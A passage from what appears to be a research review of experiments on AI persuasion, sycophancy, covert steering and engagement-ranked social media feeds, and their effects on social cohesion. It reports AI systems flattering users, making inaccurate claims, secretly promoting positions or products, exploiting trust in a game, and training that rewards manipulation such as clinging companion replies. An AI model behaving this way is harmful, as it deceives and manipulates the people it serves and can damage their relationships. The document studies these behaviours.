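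Critch and Russell relate the story to a more general problem they call racketeering, in which a system trained to increase its own use learns to create problems that only it can solve. In a companion story, governments use AI software to mediate their disputes. The software settles each dispute to the satisfaction of the officials involved, but makes the agreements more and more complicated. Eventually the governments can't manage without it, and their relations decline.

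The argument depends most on the premise that nervous users accept more suggestions, which Critch and Russell assume without offering data. The premise could easily be false, since users might just as well switch off a helper that makes email unpleasant, or move to a competitor's more cheerful one. But competition would be a weak remedy if people enjoy the feeling of support and don't connect it with their growing unease about their friends.

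The premise is at least easy to test. A company could randomly assign users to receive drafts with explanations that mention possible offence or drafts with neutral explanations, then compare how many drafts each group sends and how much each group trusts the people they write to. In the story, the developers wish they had simply asked users, "how are you feeling about your email today?"

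## Controlled experiments on AI persuasion

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, for example that the government should build more social housing, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to one of two groups. One group chats with an AI instructed to change their minds, or reads a text it wrote. The other is a control group, which might chat with an AI about whether cats make better pets than dogs. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

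The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If both groups start at 50, and the persuasion group ends at 62 and the control group at 52, the AI moved opinion by 10 points, not 12. Without a control group, researchers would credit the AI with changes that happen anyway, because people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. The average also doesn't show how many people changed their minds, since everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50 and the rest not at all.

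### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. Chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

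Larger models persuaded more, but size mattered less than many people had feared. Using ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. How a company finishes training a model can therefore matter more than a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Across the experiments, such training made models up to 51% more persuasive. It helped the commercial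 models much less, perhaps because their draft replies were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

A model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts based on well-known psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

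Many of those claims were inaccurate. The researchers had an AI with web search rate 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, but the more persuasive methods tended to produce less accurate claims. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move opinion by about 16 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

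The false claims do not seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model makes false claims because it tries to produce as many relevant facts as possible and runs out of good ones. The campaign chatbot in the transport levy example would therefore tend to make false claims as well as leave facts out, even if nobody wanted it to lie.

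### Does it help to know the listener?

The theory that AI could split a society's shared view of the world depends on tailoring messages to each group. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out that such targeting assumes different people respond differently to the same message. If they don't, the best message for one group is also the best for the others. Researchers dispute the assumption, though Salvi and colleagues think most scholars accept that targeting works.

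Personalisation had only a small effect in the British experiments. Giving models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, or training them on data about age, gender and party, increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average and never by more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the large advantage that conversation had in the British experiments.

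These results are weaker evidence against the splitting theory than they appear. Even a chatbot with no profile of a user can respond to what the user types, so the experiments measure only how much more persuasive it becomes when it has information about the user in advance. More importantly, a campaign could still promise different things to different groups even if tailoring made no message more persuasive.

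### Chatbots in election campaigns

Lin and colleagues applied the design to real election campaigns in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly matched 2,306 Americans with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that three rounds of messages moved participants about 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate on a 100-point scale. For comparison, they estimate that political advertising moves vote choice by less than one percentage point.

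Supporters of the chatbot's candidate became slightly firmer, while opponents moved further. A co-author quoted in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* said the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. (404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* gives the second figure as 1.51.) In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, the effects were about three times as large as in the US. This is probably because Americans had firmer opinions of two very familiar candidates, but the experiments did not test this.

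The chatbots again persuaded people mainly by citing facts. When the researchers stopped them from doing so, the persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for the more right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had instructed them to stick to facts. Voters on opposing sides who each consulted a chatbot that favoured their own candidate could therefore receive evidence of quite different quality, even if no campaign had planned it.

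### AI against skilled people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. Participants in Britain exchanged typed messages with a partner without being told whether it was a person or a machine. On policy questions, the AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than a control conversation did, a much larger effect than any group of humans achieved.

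| Human persuaders | Opinion shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and looking at what it would have written in their place. They then used more facts, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

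Most of this lead seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This is a good reason not to extend the result to conversations on a doorstep or at a family dinner, where nobody can make arguments that quickly. All the persuaders were also strangers, and a friend's opinion may persuade people more than any number of facts.

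The AI's advantage did extend to charitable donations. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years.

Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims also left people feeling as well informed as true ones did. Most people misled in these conversations didn't notice, so the experience is unlikely to have lowered their trust in others.

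### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then had an AI argue against those reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other. A standard deviation measures how much answers vary between people, and is often used to compare studies with different scales. The average effect across nine earlier and later trials of such AI dialogues is smaller, at 0.45 standard deviations, but still large for a single conversation.

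In November 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested why the original dialogue works by removing or changing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 Americans (*Just the Facts*, 2026). In the first experiment, the standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. The reduction was about as large when participants knew the AI would try to change their minds (9.1 points), when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate (11.9), when the AI only tried to inform (11.6), and when it wrote half as much (13.8). But when its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned argument, the AI turned to stories and sympathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

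The second experiment added a control group. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 1.4 points in the control group. Among participants who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23% ended up leaning against it. A single message that addressed the participant's own reasons was about 79% as effective as the full dialogue. Belief fell somewhat more among people who trusted AI more, but it still fell by more than 10 points among those with little trust in it.

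The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points between versions, so warmth or a neutral manner may still help a little. But most of the effect clearly came from facts, as in the political experiments. This counts against the common view that believers in conspiracy theories are immune to evidence. It also suggests that a patient and well-informed person could persuade them too, although few people know enough to answer whatever theory a stranger brings up.

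The result is encouraging but indirect evidence about cohesion, because Costello and colleagues measured belief in the conspiracy theory, not trust in the accused institution. People may distrust that institution for other reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which AI had the opposite effect and persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

### Chatbots that speak for the other side

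Several experiments have measured feelings towards people instead of opinions on policy. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,960 people, letting American Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. Many partisans don't want to meet the other side at all, so the researchers began by having participants choose between a three-minute conversation about immigration and a period contemplating their own death. Participants found talking with a real opponent about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of contemplating death, and talking with the chatbot about as unpleasant as 5.1 minutes.

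The conversations themselves improved feelings towards the other party. In one study, Democrats who had spent ten minutes learning what a chatbot "Republican" thought about environmental policy rated Republicans at 29 on the 100-point feeling thermometer, compared with 17 among those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot or played Space Invaders. This is probably because people had misjudged each other's views. In another study, Democrats thought the average Republican opposed buying green products, but the average Republican mildly favoured it. The chatbots' views were more extreme than those of real partisans, but still closer to the truth than many participants' guesses.

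The most useful test for cohesion measured whether people would talk with a real political opponent. In it, 1,069 participants chatted with a chatbot for five minutes about either immigration or pets, then chose between talking with a member of the other party and contemplating death for three minutes. Of those who had discussed immigration, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had discussed pets. The difference of six percentage points is modest, but it is a change in behaviour towards opponents, which hardly any persuasion experiments measure.

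Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, independently varied a chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. The 1,983 American participants each picked an issue they cared about and exchanged up to four messages with the chatbot. The comparison group talked with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, because most political conversation is like this. Affective polarization started at 47.5 points. Compared with that group, it ended 5.3 points lower among participants whose chatbot was from the opposing party but agreed with them, and 3.1 points lower among those whose chatbot was from their own party but disagreed.

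The reduction from an agreeing opponent is more encouraging, because it came mostly from people feeling warmer towards the other party. With a disagreeing ally, people mostly just felt cooler towards their own. Participants' views on the issue did not change, so hostility can fall without people changing their minds. They also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, and might avoid them if they weren't paid to take part.

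Talking with an AI doesn't reliably reduce political polarization. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that conversations with an AI about a political issue did not reduce the difference in how people saw the two parties, compared with tasks that involved no AI. The researchers had expected people to soften most when they argued for the opposite view, but those who argued for their own view with an AI softened more, by 0.21 standard deviations. This may be because people relax once they feel they have been listened to.

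In all these studies, an AI played the other side or helped with an argument. Mediation differs because the AI helps real opponents talk to each other, and a human opponent can judge, interrupt and take offence. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pairs of real opponents became less polarized after talking about their perfect day, but not after debating their disagreements. Political conversations with a chatbot may have gone better because participants did not risk losing face in front of another person.

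### How long the changes last

Most of these effects shrink quickly, whether they are worrying or welcome.

| Study | What the conversation changed | Time since | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 1.0 of 9.8 points, too little to tell from zero |
| Kim and colleagues | Affective polarization | At least 4 weeks | No detectable difference |
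| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference for a US candidate | Over a month | About a third |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions on British policies | 5–10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |

The small effect remaining in the last row is still larger than that of the human persuaders, which was no longer detectable. This remaining effect also makes it unlikely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. However, about four and a half months later, people who had talked with the AI or a canvasser donated no more from a new bonus than the control group.

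Changes in conspiracy beliefs last longer than changes in political opinions and feelings, perhaps because someone who learns why a flag can appear to wave on the Moon rarely hears a rebuttal, while news and friends keep reinforcing people's earlier political views. If so, a single conversation will seldom do lasting harm or good to social cohesion. Repeated conversations might, but most of these experiments tested only one.

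### When persuasion unites and when it divides

Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, expect AI persuasion to affect social cohesion, but much of the evidence they describe concerns views on policies such as a carbon tax or gun control. We can infer little about cohesion from a change of opinion on a tax unless we know who moved and in which direction. Suppose half the public rates a policy at 30 and half at 70, and a conversation with a chatbot moves people who disagree with it 10 points towards its position and those who already agree 2 points further. This is roughly the pattern that Lin and colleagues found.

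| Who talks with which chatbot | Opponents | Supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody talks with one | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Everyone talks with one that favours the policy | 40 | 72 | 32 |
| Chance decides which side each person hears | 34 | 66 | 32 |
| Everyone hears the other side | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Everyone hears their own side | 28 | 72 | 44 |

Because people who disagree with the chatbot have more room to move towards its position, opinions converge in every case except the last. A more persuasive AI would strengthen whichever effect occurs. If the shifts were twice as large, the gap in opinion would shrink to 24 when everyone hears the case for the policy and grow to 48 when everyone hears their own side.

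The effect therefore depends more on which arguments each person hears than on how persuasive the AI is. Experiments assign those arguments at random, which makes persuasion look more unifying than it may be elsewhere. Outside experiments, people can choose a chatbot that shares their politics, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user would produce the result in the last row even if nobody chose it for its politics. The gap widens by only 4 points in the example, but people may have such conversations every week, and nobody knows whether the effects add up.

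A narrower gap in opinion isn't always good for cohesion, either, since a single persuader may have manufactured the agreement, as an elite can in Kunievsky's model. Kim and colleagues found that people's feelings about the other side can change while their opinions stay the same. Someone might also come to support a tax but still despise the people who supported it first.

### From paid participants to ordinary life

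In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a persuasive machine. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday use of an AI assistant. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, some of whom had one openly persuasive chat about basic income at the end.

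The single open chat moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034. In a ballot on the question, the open chat would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about one, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

The main obstacle was that the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, because people mostly used it for other things. It mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the hidden-persuasion group had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. Those who did saw a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

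Timing explains some of the difference, but not most of it. The survey measured the open chat's effect within minutes and the hidden remarks' effect up to several weeks later. But even among participants whose conversations had offered an opportunity for a hidden remark in the 24 hours before the survey, the hidden campaign's effect was 0.10 standard deviations, under a third of the open chat's.

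This is the best available evidence on whether an assistant that people use for hours could influence them far more than a campaign that gets minutes of their time. Participants used the assistant for hours but spent very few minutes on any one political subject. Real users probably give an assistant even fewer chances to influence them, because these participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that in one week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting.

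A determined company could go further than this experiment by training the model to persuade, instead of just changing its instructions, or by pushing a general political slant across many topics. The result also doesn't carry over to persuasion that people seek out, such as a believer's long argument with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory, or to AI companions, whose emotional hold on users doesn't depend on discussing politics.

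Even in the restrained version, participants in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely than the control group to call the assistant biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their stated trust in it was no lower than the control group's. This kind of suspicion may itself limit persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT argued against common economic misconceptions and changed fewer minds when participants believed it was politically biased. In both experiments people became warier of a machine, but neither tested whether they also became warier of other people.

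## Controlled experiments on AI advice, companions and steered choices

In most persuasion experiments, the AI argues for a position assigned by researchers. But when people ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, it often takes their side. Researchers call this tendency to agree with and flatter the user sycophancy. It is more directly relevant to social cohesion than a change of opinion about a tax, because the advice affects how the user treats someone outside the conversation.

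### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done, then tested how such endorsement affects people. They used another AI model to identify which answers explicitly approved and which explicitly disapproved, and calculated the endorsement rate from those answers alone. If 30 answers in 100 approve, 20 disapprove and 50 do neither, the rate is 60%. An early version from 2025 reported two of the paper's three experiments and described the methods more fully.

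Reddit users and professional columnists endorsed the person's actions in 39% of their answers to 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The AI models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also endorsed 47% of harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but the models cleared 51% of them. Unlike the comparison on ordinary requests, this result can't on its own distinguish flattery from poor judgement, because a model that chose verdicts at random would also clear about half the posters. We would also need to know how often the models condemn people whom readers cleared.

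The three experiments involved 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from that forum, then read a reply that either approved of their conduct or agreed with the readers who had blamed them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite. Participants then rated whether they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, act to improve things or change something about themselves.

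After the flattering reply, people were 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship in the imagined quarrels, and 10% less willing in the real ones, a difference of about half a point on a 7-point scale. The result for real quarrels is the most relevant of the three and also the smallest, perhaps because people already have a firm view of a quarrel they lived through. Those who had talked with the flattering chatbot also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again, and some called it "objective".

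These results concern intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised to anyone. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the imagined quarrels. In it, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because people often took neutral answers as approval. The 10% is therefore the difference between a chatbot that supports the user and one that condemns them, and part of it may be due to criticism making people more willing to apologise. No independent person judged who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some people who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

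Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery works by narrowing the user's attention, since the flattering answers mentioned the other person's view less often. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later found evidence against this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, which compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people. After one conversation, users of the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Some of the original effect may therefore depend on comparing the flattering chatbot with a critical one.

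Warning people doesn't seem to help much. Several of the same researchers repeated the live-chat procedure with 2,610 people, all of whom talked with a flattering chatbot (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026). With no other chatbot for comparison, the study didn't retest the main effect. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered their trust in its integrity by 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't detectably change their willingness to repair the conflict. When asked to look for flattery, participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated chatbots designed to flatter as far more sycophantic than others, but recognising flattery may not be enough to resist it. Political argument seems to differ, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT changed fewer minds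 when people thought it was biased.

### Whether flattery drives people apart

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether a chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes opinions apart. The study covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, supporting a public policy, sharing money with another person and contributing to a common fund. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after talking with an ordinary one, or after talking with one instructed to be more flattering.

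The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the chatbot to push users apart. One likely reason it didn't is that a one-sided answer can still contain useful information. About 38% of the chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and some would have been new to the user. The more flattering chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't drive them apart.

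Participants found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but they compared approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared some flattery with a lot of it. People may like agreement only up to a point. Flattery could also do more harm in personal relationships than in the investment decisions that Conlon and Schwardmann studied, because in a quarrel the chatbot has only the user's account of the other person.

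### Steering people towards a hidden goal

An AI can also influence choices without giving any advice. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, either of which might give a reward. The researchers steered them in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network on the choices of 484 earlier players until it could predict what a person would choose next.
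2. They trained a second AI, by trial and error against this artificial player, to make it favour one square. The second AI had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply make one of them better.
3. They let the second AI assign the rewards for 157 new people.

These people chose the target square 70% of the time. The AI showed them nothing false. It had learned to place rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that one.

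The same researchers also had an AI play the trustee in a ten-round version of the trust game. An AI trained to maximise its own earnings returned a lot of money at first, which encouraged people to invest, then sharply cut what it returned and gave nothing back in the last round. Chatbots that build trust to defraud people follow a similar pattern. Another AI, trained to equalise earnings, returned more, and people invested more with it as the game went on. The method can therefore build cooperation as well as exploit it. The exploited players did not then play with a human stranger, so the experiment did not test trust between people.

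Later experiments used conversation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people made hypothetical purchases or decided how to handle emotional problems with an AI assistant. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as blaming oneself. Some assistants tried to help, and others had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option. For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro randomly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 frequent readers choose a real e-book from it.

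| Decision | What the researchers counted | Comparison group | AI with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical purchases | Switches to a harmful option | 28% | 61% |
| Hypothetical emotional problems | Switches to a harmful option | 13% | 42% |
| Choosing an e-book | Choices of a sponsored book | 22% | 61% |

Sabour and colleagues give the first comparison figure as 36% in their summary. The e-book comparison group used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first did little better than the search page, at 27%, so most of the effect came from what the persuasive chatbot wrote.

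Only 22% of the people that chatbot steered noticed any bias. Its success rate was 56% when people received an advance warning and saw explicit "Sponsored" labels, a drop that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take $1. Roughly a third had first chosen the book. That share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot, including the group that was warned, and by about 1 point among those who had used the search page. Learning about the influence therefore made some people reject what they had chosen, but we can't infer from a decision about a book whether they also trusted other people less.

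The largest of these studies, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model secretly promoted a policy position, an investment or a fictitious health supplement. Some versions had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while others had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. The comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

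When the model was given manipulative instructions, people in all three areas switched to the promoted side more often with the model than with the cards. When it was given only the goal, this was still true for policies and investments, but not for supplements. The results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so findings from Western participants may not hold elsewhere.

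On policy questions, the model changed people's views and behaviour about equally whether or not it was told to manipulate them, even though manipulative tactics appeared in 30% of its replies with those instructions and 9% without them. Sabour and colleagues likewise found that adding a list of psychological tactics did not significantly increase harmful choices. A company or regulator that looked only for guilt trips and false urgency could therefore miss an AI that steers people just as well by other means.

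### How training can reward manipulation nobody intended

In the conversational experiments, researchers gave the AI its hidden goal. Training on user approval can lead to similar behaviour without anyone choosing such a goal:

1. A developer collects ratings that show which replies users prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model to predict those ratings.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its replies get higher predicted ratings.
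4. Users rate a reply when they read it, so the ratings don't reflect whether it later cost them a friend.

Training a chatbot on users' preferences can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. Suppose a chatbot initially takes the user's side in half of all quarrels, and 55% of users prefer replies that do. A common form of this training multiplies the chatbot's odds of taking the user's side by *e* to the power *r*/*β*. Here *r* is how much higher the reply that takes the user's side scores, about 0.2 for a 55% preference, and *β* is how strongly the developer ties the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. The chatbot ends up taking the user's side 88% of the time when *β* is 0.1. When *β* is 0.05, it does so 98% of the time, so the 45% of users who prefer the other reply hardly ever get it.

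Cheng and colleagues think that training has probably already made models more flattering. Their experiments found that users rated flattery highly, but didn't include training a model on those ratings. One case that suggests they may be right is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 after a public backlash over its flattery. But Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery over time. Users' dislike of excessive flattery may limit how flattering models become.

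Training on engagement, such as the length of a conversation, could be worse, because people sometimes stay in conversations they don't enjoy. Suppose a companion chatbot, one designed to act as a friend or partner, sometimes answers a goodbye with "I'll be lonely without you", and a few users stay for ten more minutes. Training that rewards longer conversations would make such replies more common, even if every user disliked them. (Social media companies face the same problem when they train ranking systems on engagement.)

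Sabour and colleagues gave one assistant a list of tactics for steering users. In emotional scenarios, it tried to make users feel good in 46% of its replies and guilty in 5%, so pressure from a companion may usually feel like affection. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, the most common manipulative tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and casting other people as outsiders or speaking ill of them. This last tactic is the most worrying for cohesion, but the researchers asked participants how much they trusted AI, not how they felt about the people it maligned. Both studies used chatbots with assigned goals, so they can't show how often commercial companion apps pressure their users or whether this keeps users away from other people.

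### Weeks of conversation

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans because a single session can't show whether a chatbot gradually changes someone's relationships. Most participants had 12 conversations about personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had none.

Participants with the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those with the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). But they spent just as much time with other people and felt just as well understood by them. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while with the flattering one this difference was only 0.13. Their relationships may have seemed less satisfying only in comparison with a chatbot that always agreed, rather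 than because they had got worse.

The difference in satisfaction is small and is between two kinds of chatbot. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the trial can't show whether people would have been more satisfied without one. The flattering chatbot didn't affect people's mood differently from the others. Surveys have linked frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but people who already feel bad may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. The three-week trial was also too short to show whether the change in satisfaction would grow over years or eventually lead people to see their friends less.

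Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe how such a change could last. In their mathematical model, people use an assistant more when it matches their own values more closely, whether or not those values suit the society around them. The values of a user and an assistant can therefore drift away from those of everyone else together, without the user relying on the assistant any less. They call this a trust trap. It follows from their assumption about why people use assistants, which they haven't tested on real users.

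Chatbots may do more good when they talk with both people in a relationship. Couples in *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026) described a chatbot as a neutral facilitator that could ease disagreements and help them see each other's point of view. *SpeakSoftly* (2026) tested a chatbot that stepped in during arguments between partners, and participants said its prompts reminded them to think about their partner's feelings. One admitted that people in an argument want to be understood but don't think about understanding the other person. These are participants' impressions, not measured changes in their relationships. Still, a chatbot that hears from both partners can't please one by simply agreeing, because the other can object.

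## Field experiments on the algorithms that rank social media feeds

Social media feeds are a much older way of steering people with machine learning than chatbots. Twitter, now called X, began ranking posts with an algorithm in 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT came out. Billions of people now use platforms with ranked feeds, which makes these feeds one of the largest uses of machine learning to steer behaviour. The platforms choose posts that keep people scrolling so that they see more advertisements. Many posts are by or about other people, so these choices could also affect what users think of each other.

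### How engagement ranking works

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* reports that Twitter users publish about 400 million new posts a day, of which each user reads a few hundred. The platform removes clearly illegal material, gathers a set of candidate posts for each user and ranks them using a model that has learned from past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to react to each post in particular ways. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. A typical system multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight, adds up the results, and shows the posts with the highest totals first.

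Suppose a feed's ranking algorithm counts a like as 1 point and a reply as 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of getting a like from a certain user and a 1% chance of getting a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A stranger's post mocking the other party's voters has a 4% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.04 + 0.6 = 0.64 and ranks first. If a reply counted as 1 point, the photo would rank first, by 0.11 to 0.10. The ranking can favour hostile posts without anyone at the company intending it, because an angry reply adds as much to the score as a friendly one.

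*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which users' reactions become data for the ranking model, whose predictions determine what users see and react to next. The model learns mostly from quick emotional reactions, because they are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. People who post also notice which posts get attention and write more like them. Lerman hypothesises that this loop amplifies hostility between groups, because attacks on outsiders provoke strong reactions, reach more people and encourage others to write similar posts.

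The early evidence for this was suggestive but correlational. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about political opponents drew more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, but they could not tell what the companies' algorithms contributed to it.

### What Twitter's algorithm favoured

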